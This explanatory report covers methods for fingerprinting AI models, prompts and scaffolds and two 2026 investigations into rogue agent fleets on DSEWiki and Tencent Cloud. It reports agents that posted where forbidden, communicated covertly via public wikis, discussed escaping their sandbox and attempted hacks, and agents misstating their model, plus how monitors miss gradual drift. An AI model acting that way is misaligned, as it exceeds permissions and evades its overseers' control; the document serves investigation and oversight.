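PhyloLM would be hard to use on a running agent. The method needs a model to continue an exact piece of text, but chat interfaces add hidden markers and instructions to whatever the user sends. Yax and colleagues considered only 14 of the 45 closed models free of such additions and put the others in a separate tree. A scaffold adds far more text than a chat interface does. The method also requires sending the agent 4,096 unfinished sentences, which an operator would probably notice.

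### Testing for a particular ancestor

Investigators may only need to know whether an agent runs some version of a particular published model. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests this with multiple-choice questions, because prompts and settings affect a model's choice of answer less than they affect its wording.

The most useful questions are ones that the published model gets wrong, because any capable model may give the right answer but unrelated models are less likely to share an unusual mistake. From 3,000 questions, Stemma selects 40 for which the published model gives the same wrong answer in nearly any order of the options, prefers that answer by a wide margin, and rarely agrees with an unrelated model. It then asks the suspect each question four times, rotating the options, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the published model's.

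In one example, Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version gave the same answer to 39 of the 40 selected questions. Qwen2.5-7B and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched on 10, the number expected from guessing. On 40 random questions the gap was much smaller, with 32 matches for the related pair and 21 for the unrelated pair.

Stemma's AUC was 0.967 across 770 pairs drawn from 56 models. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so guessing gives 0.5. At a cutoff that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of the related ones. A match at that cutoff would raise an investigator's estimate of the chance that two models are related from 1% to about 47%. The false-match rate is rough because it represents only about seven errors among 672 unrelated pairs.

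Stemma allows for unknown models, since a suspect can match none of the published models that investigators try. But a match does not show direct descent, because Zhang and colleagues also count siblings as related. A match also gives no information about the prompt, scaffold or operator.

Another test varied the system prompts, reasoning instructions, retrieved documents and sampling settings of seven chat models. The AUC was 0.995, higher than in the main test, perhaps because these changes did not alter the models' weights.

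Other methods did much worse in the same benchmark. One was LLMPrint, which searches for strange-looking prompts that make a base model slightly more likely to output one arbitrary token than another, then checks whether they have the same effect on the suspect model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMPrint on about 700 variants of five base models and reported a high detection rate with almost no false matches. In Stemma's benchmark, its AUC was 0.516, barely better than guessing.

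Much of the difference seems to come from the interface, although results deserve caution when researchers test their competitors' methods. For half of the published models, the benchmark took the fingerprint from raw text and then queried many suspects through a chat format. When it used raw text for both, a rival method that compares next tokens scored 0.988, ahead of Stemma's 0.965. A method that is highly accurate on a bare model may therefore be less accurate on an agent.

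Stemma has two other limitations. To choose its questions, it needs the published model's scores for each possible answer, which are easy to get for open-weight models but often unavailable for proprietary ones. It was also tested on the assumption that nobody was trying to evade detection, but an operator who knew which question set Stemma used could retrain a model on those questions.

A model can also have several ancestors, or none that investigators know of. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, return a set of likely ancestors instead of one best match:

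1. Measure how much each candidate's output differs from the suspect's on many prompts.
2. For every prompt, shuffle these differences among the candidates. Repeat this 1,000 times to see how close the closest candidate would appear by chance.
3. If the real closest candidate stands out in this comparison at the 5% level, move it into the set and start again with the rest.
4. Stop when the closest remaining candidate no longer stands out.

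If the procedure stops in the first round, the set is empty. In a test with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. All the models had 3 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the models that replicated in the tests by Air and colleagues.

The procedure is "provable" only in part. With enough prompts, it should miss a listed ancestor at most 5% of the time, but there is no equally general limit on how many unrelated models it accepts. The test also starts from the assumption that all the candidates are equally far from the suspect. The Common Crawl cluster in PhyloLM shows that some unrelated models are closer than others, and with enough prompts the test might mistake one of these for an ancestor. Qiu and colleagues drew their unrelated candidates at random, which makes the choice easier than it would be among close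 relatives.

### Recognizing a hidden prompt

Investigators who have recovered one agent's prompt can test whether another agent uses it. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2025) presents Prompt Detective, which checks statistically whether a group of the suspect's responses differs from a group produced under the known prompt. *PROMPRINT* (Lee, Lv and Lee, 2026) uses the first token of each response to detect cloned apps. A test for exact reuse could still miss a descendant such as the June agent, whose prompt was nearly identical to the March agent's.

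White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, try to match agents when neither agent's prompt is known. They first showed that a classifier using word choice, punctuation and reply length could pick the right base model out of six 98% of the time. It could also tell two sizes of the same OpenAI model apart with 95% accuracy.

Prompts were harder to identify. Choosing between two known prompts was about 91% accurate on average, but below 80% when one was a paraphrase of the other. With more than two candidates, accuracy rarely, if ever, exceeded 63%. This approach also needs about 1,000 labeled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, which investigators will not have for an agent they have just discovered.

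For unknown prompts, the researchers trained a neural network to take two conversations as input and predict whether they came from the same agent. A "detective" model held ordinary conversations with the agents on 70 topics, such as customer support and negotiation, and the network received only the agents' side. The researchers trained it on 15 prompts and tested it on five others. In each test pair, both agents had the same base model and discussed the same topic, so the network had to rely on the effects of the prompt.

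The AUC was 0.768 with one conversation per agent, compared with 0.59 for counting shared words. It rose to 0.83 with five conversations and 0.943 with fifty. Even with fifty, a cutoff that wrongly matched 7.3% of the different agents found only 76.1% of the true matches. A match at that cutoff has a likelihood ratio of about 10, so it would raise a 1% chance of a shared prompt to roughly 10%. Fifty conversations are practical with a public chatbot, but White and colleagues suggest that three to five is more realistic for scammers.

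The method still worked fairly well when conditions changed. The AUC was 0.75 on base models missing from its training. When another model paraphrased every reply, the AUC fell by 0.10, but using ten conversations per agent brought it to 0.94. But all 8,400 test pairs came from only five prompts, which a language model had written to produce clearly different roles and styles, and criminals' prompts may be more alike.

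The researchers also ran tests on real conversations. For five airline assistants, with names and flight details removed, the AUC was 0.867 for single conversations and 0.927 for sets of fifty. For suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp, the AUC was 0.96, but it fell to 0.81 once the researchers removed messages that the same account had repeated. A correct match in the scammer test meant the same account, which is closer to identifying an operator than the laboratory tests were. The models and prompts these accounts used were unknown.

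The main weakness for lineage analysis is that White and colleagues count two agents as the same only if they share both a prompt and a base model. By that definition, the March and June agents are different, and the main test does not show whether the network could detect one prompt running on two unrelated models.

### Recognizing whole agents

Other researchers have studied agents' actions instead of their conversation. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) used pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) used the steps that coding agents took while solving benchmark problems, such as searching, editing and running tests. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) used clicks, scrolls and keypresses that a script recorded on the web pages agents visited. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues,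 2026) gave coding agents tasks designed to reveal their habits.

| Study | What it identifies | Choices | "None of these" allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghaleb | Product | 5 | No | 97.2% (F1) |
| Oderinwale | Model and scaffold together | 10 | No | 85.7% |
| *Known By Their Actions* | Model | 14 | No | Up to 96% (F1) |
| Wang and colleagues, first test | Model | 24 | No | 91.4% to 98.9% |
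| Wang and colleagues, second test | Model | 24 | Yes | About 80% |

F1 combines the share of an agent's cases that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that agent. None of these studies identifies an operator. Thousands of people use the same coding products, so knowing that an agent is Devin or Cursor does little to narrow down who is running it.

Ghaleb's 97.2% result for pull requests is high partly because 65% of the 33,580 pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex, one of the easiest products to recognize. The figure is an average weighted by each product's number of pull requests. If all five products counted equally, it would be about 89%. The classifier correctly identified only 57% of the 458 pull requests from Claude Code and attributed 137 of them to Devin.

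The most useful clue was how often an agent wrote multi-line commit messages (the notes that accompany a change). A product's developer could alter that habit with one sentence in the system prompt. Ghaleb did not train on early pull requests and test on later ones, so it is unknown how quickly the fingerprints go out of date. This matters a great deal when comparing sightings months apart.

Wang and colleagues used three kinds of task, which show whether the agent checks its work after editing a file, how it responds to a temporary failure, and what it does when the written specification contradicts the tests. Each task has two versions with a small controlled difference, so a full fingerprint takes six runs. The second test added unlisted models from the same families, and the score was 80%, much lower than in the first test. This score is the average of the share of listed models accepted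 and the share of unlisted models rejected.

Behavior can also point to a different ancestor than the weights do. One agent in Oderinwale's study ran SWE-agent-LM-32B, which its developers made by training Qwen2.5-32B on records of Claude 3.7 solving problems. Its sequence of actions differed from Claude's by 0.25 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), about half the usual difference between models. Comparing weights would connect this model only to Qwen. Models released around the same time also tended to behave alike, so a resemblance is weak evidence of distillation.

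*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguishes web agents by the timing of their network traffic, how they set up encrypted connections, the format of their web requests, and their actions in the browser. Connection settings normally come from the software, so they should stay the same when the model changes. They would probably be more useful for comparing the March and June agents than a model classifier, which should detect only that the models are different. However, two unrelated agents built with the same browser software might also have matching connection settings.

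### When the scaffold changes

A published accuracy figure usually describes one way of running the model. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2025), in *LLMmap*, identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from as few as eight questions, and designed the method to work under unknown system prompts. Siposova (2026), in *From Lab to Wild*, tested it on agents for the security company Lasso. She put 13 models into three applications (a customer service bot, an email assistant and a research assistant) and changed how each one ran:

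| Setup | Exact model identified | At least the right family or developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24 of 39 | 34 of 39 |
| Ordinary agent | 20 of 39 | 34 of 39 |
| Agent that replies only in German | 15 of 39 | 23 of 39 |
| Agent with a restrictive prompt | 7 of 39 | 19 of 39 |

The fall from 24 to 20 could easily be chance. The result for the restrictive prompt, which required the model to follow a rigid format, use a tool on every turn, and not identify itself, is much clearer. LLMmap also outputs confidence signals, but for the German and restrictive agents these no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, so an investigator would get a few correct identifications without being able to tell which they were.

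This test was small and used older models. Siposova did not vary the tools, memory and software separately, so the results do not show which part of a scaffold makes agents harder to identify. She also had a language model question the agents and guess which model each one ran on. It was right in about 8% of the ordinary cases and 3% of the restrictive ones, and 86% of its guesses were Claude or GPT.

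Oderinwale's data include one direct comparison of scaffolds. Claude 3.5 ran in both SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its next step, and Agentless, which follows a mostly fixed sequence. It took 42 different procedures to account for 90% of Claude 3.5's behavior in SWE-agent, but only one in Agentless. Someone comparing the two records would have little reason to suspect that the same model produced both.

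The two influences are harder to separate in the rest of that study. Agents built on the Moatless scaffold were almost perfectly recognizable, but Moatless ran only DeepSeek-V3, and no other scaffold ran that model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of agent behavior for likewise pairing different scaffolds with different models.

Wang and colleagues dealt with the problem by collecting a separate set of reference behaviour for each of three scaffolds. Accuracy was above 91% in all three, but the references for one scaffold are not meant for use with another. To identify the model in a homemade scaffold, investigators would need to recover the scaffold and then run every candidate model in it. They could do that with the March agent's scaffold, but not if they had seen only the agent's messages.

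Stemma may be less affected because it uses fixed answers. But its 0.995 came from models with altered prompts and settings, not from agents that refuse questions or call a tool on every turn. Stemma counts invalid answers as mismatches, so an agent that refuses to answer multiple-choice questions would look unrelated to its real ancestor.

### Following a population and linking sessions

Investigators may also want to know whether a group of agents is changing, even if they cannot identify any of them. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, ask every agent the same questions at regular intervals and convert the answers into lists of numbers. They use the distances between these lists to calculate one value for the whole group at each step. An alarm goes off if the value moves too far from its earlier average. For example, if earlier values averaged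 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the limit was three standard deviations, any value below 8.5 or above 11.5 would set off the alarm.

The researchers tried this in a simulation of five GPT-4o-mini agents that learned by asking each other questions. Some of the correct answers changed over time. When the researchers based the limits on an early period and kept them fixed, normal learning repeatedly set off the alarm. Basing the limits on the most recent 200 steps mostly solved this.

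The moving limits, however, could miss gradual changes. In another experiment, one agent began giving other agents a useless stock phrase instead of real answers. The alarm caught the switch when it happened over 10 steps, but mostly missed it over 800 steps because the limits moved along with the group, even though the other agents' accuracy suffered. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this tradeoff.

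Gradual self-improvement could escape notice in the same way. A sudden jump would be easier to detect, but the chart does not show whether a new model, prompt, scaffold or set of memories caused it. Monitoring also requires querying every agent repeatedly, which a company can do with its own agents but an investigator usually cannot do with someone else's.

*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to identifying an operator. It covers attacks that one attacker spreads over several independent agents, so that each agent's defenses are exposed to only a fragment. The method describes each session by its tool use, timing and prompt style, then scores how similar two sessions are. It can link sessions from an unknown campaign because it needs no labeled examples from that campaign.

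*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* reports an AUC of 0.82 for linking sessions, while methods designed to judge one session at a time performed close to chance. The signal persisted when attackers tried to disguise themselves without knowing the method's outputs. But the researchers constructed the attacks, and real campaigns may be more varied or more alike.

The agents in these sessions are the attacker's targets. If an AI agent were carrying out the attack, the method could also help trace it, but the timing and style might belong to the agent instead of its operator. Analysts could then attribute two criminals' attacks to one campaign because both used the same agent, or split one criminal's attacks into two campaigns because the criminal switched agents.

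## What investigators traced in 2026

In September and October 2026, volunteer researchers tried to identify two groups of agents they had found on the open internet. One group had posted messages on DSEWiki, a German wiki. The other had run on Tencent's cloud platform and collected data from a Chinese map service. The researchers had only traces on public websites to work from, without the agents' weights, prompts or scaffolds. In both cases the company running the agents later acknowledged them, so it is possible to check some of the researchers' conclusions.

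### The agents on DSEWiki

On 4 September, four members of the Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSEWiki, a 25-year-old site that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were supposed to read the web without posting to it. They seemed to be working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each, and they used the wiki to share answers and techniques.

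The agents posted under more than 3,700 names they had chosen themselves, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The names alone prove little, since anybody can type "OpenAI" into a wiki. Each agent had apparently been told that it was running on a different, randomly assigned date, so "Mar26" does not show when the agent was active. Ordering the sightings by the dates in the names would therefore give the wrong history, but the wiki's edit log has the real times.

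Network addresses were better evidence. Of roughly 17,000 agent edits on DSEWiki, 98.5% came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud platform that OpenAI and many other companies use. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a request from an address that OpenAI lists for its page-fetching tool. That tool made 380,901 requests in June alone. OpenAI's software was therefore very likely involved, but an outside customer could have been running OpenAI's models on Azure.

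The Nightingale researchers thought an OpenAI customer was unlikely to be responsible for the activity. Six weeks of activity on this scale would have been expensive for an outsider, and the researchers could not find the tasks in any public test. They also expected that OpenAI's safeguards for customers would have blocked some of what the agents attempted.

The researchers' most striking evidence was that on 21 June, people apparently began browsing the wiki from 13 addresses that a public registry lists under "OpenAI OpCo, LLC". The researchers attributed another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees because the browsing looked similar, which is weaker evidence than a registry entry. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June, except for a brief return on 1 and 2 July. The visits show that somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki. The sudden stop suggests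 that OpenAI could switch the agents off, although it could have done that to a customer's agents as well as its own.

### What OpenAI acknowledged

OpenAI did not accept responsibility at first. It told Reuters that the activity in Germany was unrelated to the July attack on Hugging Face, and that it could not respond to a report it had not seen, according to Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026). In a post on X on 5 September, it described the "wiki incident" as misalignment, meaning the models had not behaved as intended. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) calls the attribution an educated guess that OpenAI later confirmed.

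OpenAI confirmed whose agents they were, but not everything the researchers inferred. It did not say in its post when it had learned of the activity. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that company officials had known for weeks. The European Commission said on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. The explanation for the sudden stop is therefore still an inference, though a convincing one.

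It is also unclear how so many agents ended up on the same forgotten wiki. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, raises the possibility that training taught the model about the site, so that later agents started out knowing where to look. That change would be heritable, and important for anyone reconstructing a lineage. The Nightingale researchers found the wiki after asking Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of site agents might use in this way. The software behind DSEWiki was second on its list of wikis. If a model from another developer could suggest the same software, agents sharing one model could easily have reached the site separately. They could also have followed links that other agents had left.

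### The search for other sites

The Nightingale team published its data with its report, and within hours other people were searching for the same agents elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Others searched for identical strings of data or for posts about the same obscure statistics.

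Inc. Russia describes several matches found by Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer:

- On a Massachusetts school's chemistry wiki, agents had written one address from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website in ten different forms. The same address appeared in a link-shortening service run by the University of Toronto.
- A Polish text forum and a wiki about games had links to the same US budget documents, with matching file and folder numbers.
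- The Polish forum also had almost 120 messages about cancer statistics from Iowa. Most dated from 16 June, the day activity on DSEWiki surged. The agents handed work to one another in wording that also appeared in thousands of DSEWiki edits.

Any one of these matches could have an innocent explanation, because people also link to budget documents. Several rare details matching on the same day are much harder to explain by chance. However, a shared document number mainly shows that the agents had the same task, since two agents with the same question would need the same document even if they had never communicated and neither descended from the other. The wording of the handovers could also come from a shared model or prompt.

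Investigators disagreed on the number of sites. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* compares six sets of findings. DeGraff counted at least 10 sites, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale team counted 23 credible finds. Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed that there were more than 10. Many of them were working from the same published data, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

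In September the sites fell into three groups:

| Sites | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DSEWiki | Names, network addresses, visits from OpenAI | Acknowledged by OpenAI |
| A core set of wikis, text-storage sites and two university link shorteners | Matches reported by most of the investigators | Probable, but not confirmed by OpenAI |
| The remaining sites | Often only a handful of posts | Mostly unconfirmed, with no company identified |

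OpenAI later found more cases itself. Mint's *OpenAI is going month by month through rogue AI agent activity* reports that on 25 September the company said it had alerted "dozens" of institutions that its agents might have acted improperly on their websites. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the number had passed 100 by 1 October. These notices support the volunteers' general conclusion, but they don't establish which sites belong on the volunteers' lists.

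Searching by known fingerprints also misses agents that chose different names or had different tasks. Once the data was public, anybody could copy the names and phrases, so a matching post from before 4 September is better evidence than a later one.

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, handled this uncertainty by grading its evidence as higher or moderate confidence. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats and identified about 30,000 scans that might have come from agents. They linked at least some of the activity to agents that other researchers had already attributed to OpenAI. They also found agent activity from 6 March, more than two months before the first post on DSEWiki, and possible activity from November 2025, so a family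 tree that treated the first DSEWiki agents as the ancestors of all the others would have started too late.

### The fleet on Tencent Cloud

Swarmchasers, a loose group of volunteers who had been looking for further OpenAI sites, used the same scanning service's records to find a different set of agents. Their full report, *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), published on 14 October, describes more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba, between 28 September and 8 October. The agents' questions were mundane. One agent found that 71% of Amap users going to Chengdu Zoo went to the north gate. The group calls the agents a fleet rather than a swarm because it found no evidence that they coordinated.

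The researchers could locate the agents' machines with some confidence because the agents' programs sent results to public inboxes, and the inbox service shows which network address created each one. All 17 inboxes that the team inspected were created from Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong, according to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’*. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports evidence that links the inboxes to the programs. One request reached an inbox a second after the inbox was created, and 35 seconds before its address appeared anywhere public. Whatever sent the request must therefore have had access to the environment that created the inbox.

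Direct requests from those machines had also passed through an intermediary server named "hysandbox-ats". Tencent uses "HY" as an abbreviation for Hunyuan, its family of AI models, so the name suggested a link to Tencent's own AI work. But anybody can rent servers from Tencent, and whoever runs an intermediary server can name it anything, as Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) points out. At this stage the evidence identified a cloud platform and suggested an operator, but it revealed very little about the model.

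### Comparing 426 programs with 12 models

To narrow down the model, the researchers looked at how the agents wrote code. They decoded 426 of the fleet's programs, then asked 12 models to write programs under similar restrictions. Exame (2026) reports two of the differences:

| | Fleet's programs | Claude models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in the opening HTML declaration | 0% | 79% to 97% |
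| Whole program on one line | About two-thirds | 3% to 10% |

An HTML document normally opens with a declaration containing the word "doctype", which can be written in capitals or lower case. Because the choice has no effect on the page, it is a good clue to who wrote the code, as a programmer's spacing habits are. If the fleet had been running one of the tested Claude models in its usual style, the probability of even ten lower-case declarations in a row would have been at most 0.21¹⁰, or about 1 in 6 million. Even if Claude had written only one program in twenty, about 17 of the 426 should have had capitals.

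Those calculations assume the programs were independent, which may be false. One sentence in a hidden system prompt, or one sample program for the agents to imitate, could have changed the style of all 426. The researchers reproduced the restrictions they could see, but they did not have the prompt. Their comparison is good evidence that Claude was not the source if the setup was ordinary, but weaker evidence if the agents ran in a setup that outsiders have not seen.

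Ruling out a model in this way is easier than identifying one. In the preliminary report of 4 October, the code had looked closer to Hunyuan and Z.ai's GLM than to Claude, according to Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026). The closest of 12 models may still be the wrong one because the list may not include the real model, whereas in most laboratory tests it does. The fleet may also have run several models.

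### Agents that called themselves Claude

The code comparison mattered because some of the agents had identified themselves as Claude. The word "claude" appeared as a label in 211 of the 1,810 scans from 4 October, or about 12%. In the full report, which uses combinations of place and address style as the unit instead of scans, the word appeared in 19% of 360 combinations. Neither figure shows what share of the agents used the name, since one agent could produce many scans.

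The researchers realized that agents were reading their preliminary report after one used the word "fleet", which the group had coined. They added text to the report's web page that human visitors could not see, offering help with fetching data. They acknowledge that the offer was misleading, since they ran the service themselves with the help of a Claude agent. Several agents replied, and the researchers asked them about their models, tasks and operators. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* quotes one answer: "Model: Claude (Anthropic), running in Claude Code." Another agent, asked which model it was, called itself only "an automated research agent".

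To test how reliable such answers were, the group asked other models who they were and which company had trained them. With no system prompt, Tencent's Hy3 identified itself as Claude in 29 of 36 tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 9 of 44. If Claude always gives its own name, it would answer "Claude" only about 1.2 times (36/29) as often as Hy3. An investigator who had thought the two models equally likely would then raise the probability of Claude from 50% to about 55% after seeing that answer.

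Language made a large difference. Neither Hy3 nor DeepSeek claimed to be Claude in 12 Chinese-language tests of each model. The researchers wrote to at least one of the agents in Chinese, so the first set of tests may not match the conditions in which the agents replied. Twelve tests are too few to show that the models never make the claim in Chinese.

A different model could call itself Claude for at least two reasons. Its developers may have trained it on text Claude wrote, including Claude's descriptions of itself, or the scaffold may have told it that it was Claude Code. The researchers consider the second explanation more plausible but could not confirm either. If it is right, "running in Claude Code" might be accurate even though the model was not Claude. The labels and the replies could also have the same cause, in which case they should not count as separate evidence.

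A similar problem affects one agent's statement that it was running in a "Tencent hysandbox". The statement agrees with the network evidence, but the offer of help was on the same page as the preliminary report, which had already named hysandbox-ats. The agent may have known the name from its own environment, or it may have been repeating what it had just read. Investigators who want to use an agent's answers as independent evidence should keep their findings away from it until they have finished questioning it.

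The group left the model unidentified because its evidence conflicted. The agents' name for themselves suggested Claude, but their code was evidence against it, and the intermediary server's name hinted at Hunyuan. Later events supported this decision. A source close to Tencent had told the researchers that the company was evaluating third-party models. Later in October, Tencent's Hunyuan unit publicly acknowledged the agents, said that they were evaluating third-party models, and denied that the activity came from its own models, according to TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*. Tencent has an obvious reason to distance its models from the incident, and outsiders cannot check its claim, but Tom's Hardware's early October report that the fleet was "likely using Tencent's Hy models" now looks doubtful.

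### Four separate attributions

In both investigations, clues that correctly identified the company could still point to the wrong model. Investigators should therefore state separately which servers the agents ran on, which model produced the text, which scaffold ran the model, and who operated the agents.

| | DSEWiki agents | Tencent Cloud fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Mostly Microsoft Azure | Tencent Cloud in Hong Kong |
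| Model | OpenAI's | Unidentified |
| Scaffold | Not recovered | Not recovered, though some agents mentioned Claude Code |
| Operator | OpenAI | Tencent |

For DSEWiki, the model and the operator turned out to have the same owner, so inferring one from the other happened to give the right answer. The same inference would have failed for the Tencent fleet. The server name "hysandbox-ats" apparently pointed to the right operator, but it seems to have misled readers who took it as evidence about the model.

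A self-reported name is weak evidence for any of the four. Many of the DSEWiki agents used OpenAI's name correctly, and the Tencent agents probably used Claude's incorrectly. Without other evidence, an investigator could not have told which use was correct. Investigators who can talk to a running agent would do better to ask it fixed multiple-choice questions like Stemma's, if it agrees to answer.

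Neither group of agents is known to have been a self-sustaining population. OpenAI and Tencent were running them, and nobody has reported that they copied themselves to new machines or paid for their own servers. The source close to Tencent described the company's project as temporary and said it had ended. A preliminary count found 238 scans by the Tencent fleet in the first six days and 1,810 on the seventh. This jump does not show that the agents were reproducing, because an operator could have produced it by starting more of them.

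## Combining the evidence into one history

Tencent's fleet apparently ran other companies' models, so knowing the operator did not reveal where the models came from. The parts of a single agent can also have separate histories. Investigators should therefore draw separate trees for the weights, the prompts and the scaffolds before they attempt a joint history. Where the trees differ, somebody may have moved a part from one lineage to another, which a single similarity score for the whole agent would hide.

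### One tree for each part

Suppose two agents have identical scaffolds (a similarity of 1), unrelated models (0) and partly similar prompts (0.5). Their average similarity is 0.5, the same as for two agents that score 0.5 on every part. But the second pair probably has a very different history, in which all the parts changed gradually and nobody swapped the model.

Virologists have this problem with influenza, whose genome comes in eight segments. When two influenza viruses infect the same cell, they can exchange segments, which is called reassortment. For *Integrating patient and whole-genome sequencing data*, researchers joined all eight segments of each virus from the 2014/15 season into one sequence and built a tree from the sequences. The tree suggested that some viruses had mixed ancestry. To find out how the segments were related, the researchers then built a tree for each segment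 and looked for viruses whose position changed from one tree to another.

Joining the segments did make the tree clearer, because it provided more data. The estimated probability that the researchers had placed one subgroup correctly rose from 0.52 in the single-gene tree to 0.99 in the joined tree. Analyzing an agent's parts separately should lose less precision, at least for weights and scaffolds, which are large enough to compare on their own. Short prompts are harder to analyze this way because they contain less to compare.

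Mixed ancestry can be common even when exchanges are rare. *Coordinated Evolution of Influenza A Surface Proteins* compared two genes in 1,376 H3N2 viruses and inferred only 15 exchanges, but 847 of the viruses (62%) descended from at least one of them.

### Five sightings

Take the March and June agents as sightings A and C, and add three more:

| Sighting | Found | Weights | Prompt | Scaffold |
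|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March | Public model 1 | Prompt 1 | Scaffold 1 |
| B | April | Public model 1 | Prompt 1 | Scaffold 1 |
| C | June | Public model 2 | Prompt 1, slightly edited | Scaffold 1, about 50 lines changed |
| D | July | Public model 1 | Prompt 2 | Scaffold 2 |
| E | September | Not recovered | Prompt 2, slightly edited | C's scaffold, a few more lines changed |

The three trees group these agents differently. By weights, A, B and D belong together, C is separate, and nobody can place E. By prompt, A, B and C form one group and D and E another. By scaffold, A, B, C and E are related, with E closest to C, and D is separate.

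A and B match in every part, so they are two sightings of one version. They share a lineage, but the match does not show that A copied itself to B's machine, since one person could have installed both.

C inherited its scaffold and prompt from A's version, or from a close relative that nobody found. The misspelt variable name makes an independent origin unlikely. If C's scaffold also still contains an unused setting for public model 1, that suggests the scaffold used to run A's model, so A's version probably came first. C's current model came from outside the lineage.

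A and D have no direct link. They merely use the same public model.

E has all of C's 50 changed lines, so its scaffold came from C's branch and not directly from A. Its prompt matches D's and mentions a tool that D's scaffold has and E's lacks. Somebody therefore probably wrote the prompt for D's scaffold, and it later moved into E. This is horizontal transfer. However, E could just as well be a descendant of D that received C's scaffold, because nothing in the files makes one part the main line of descent. Investigators can avoid choosing by labeling each arrow with the part that it carries:

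| From | To | Part passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Public model 1 | A and B, D | Weights |
| Public model 2 | C | Weights |
| A and B | C | Prompt and scaffold |
| C | E | Scaffold |
| D | E | Prompt |

E has two parents, so the history needs a network instead of a tree. (Merged models create the same problem within the weights alone.)

Investigators can do this by hand for five sightings but would need software for hundreds. *TreeKnit* (Barrat-Charlaix, Vaughan and Neher, 2022) describes a program that takes the trees for two influenza segments, looks for groups that are compatible in both, and infers exchanges from the remaining differences. On simulated histories, the program was as accurate as a much slower statistical method. In the example, the prompt and scaffold trees disagree only about E, so a single transfer can explain the difference.

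Influenza is simpler than agents in that the viruses exchange whole segments. Someone who builds an agent can take ten functions from another scaffold and write the rest from scratch, so an analyst has to divide the scaffold itself. Li and colleagues did this for malware source code by tracing the reuse of each function and then adding up the results for each program. This lets an analyst see which functions a program borrowed and what they do.

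Trees can also disagree because one of them is wrong. Twelve of the open-source programs that Haq and colleagues tested had no merges in their history, yet the algorithm added 24 extra-parent links to six of them. One of these links appeared in PuTTY because the algorithm attached version 0.50 to 0.48 instead of 0.49, then attributed the functions that 0.49 and 0.50 shared to a merge.

One precaution is to require two methods to agree. *Whole-genome-based phylogenomic analysis of the Belgian 2016–2017 influenza A(H3N2) outbreak season* looked for reassortment by comparing the trees by eye and by running a detection program. It kept a result only if both methods found it, each with at least 95% confidence.

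### What to record for each sighting

To draw such a network, and to correct it later, investigators need the same information about every sighting. The record for E might look like this:

| Item | Record for E |
|---|---|
| Collected | 14 September |
| Created | Between 20 June and 14 September (the scaffold needs a library released on 20 June) |
| Recovered | Prompt, scaffold and settings, with a hash of each file |
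| Missing | Weights, because the model ran behind an API; memory, because someone had wiped part of the disk |
| Scaffold match | C, high confidence: all 50 changed lines |
| Prompt match | D, moderate confidence: long shared passages, but the search for a public copy was brief |

The date an agent file was collected is only the latest date it could have been created. Virologists also have samples with missing or misleading dates. *Widespread Reassortment Shapes the Evolution and Epidemiology of Bluetongue Virus* estimated the ages of 11 samples with no original date and of nine that laboratories had grown through more than 40 rounds of culture. Agent files can change after collection too, since running a recovered agent may add entries to its memory. Investigators should therefore keep an untouched copy of each file and mark estimated dates as estimates.

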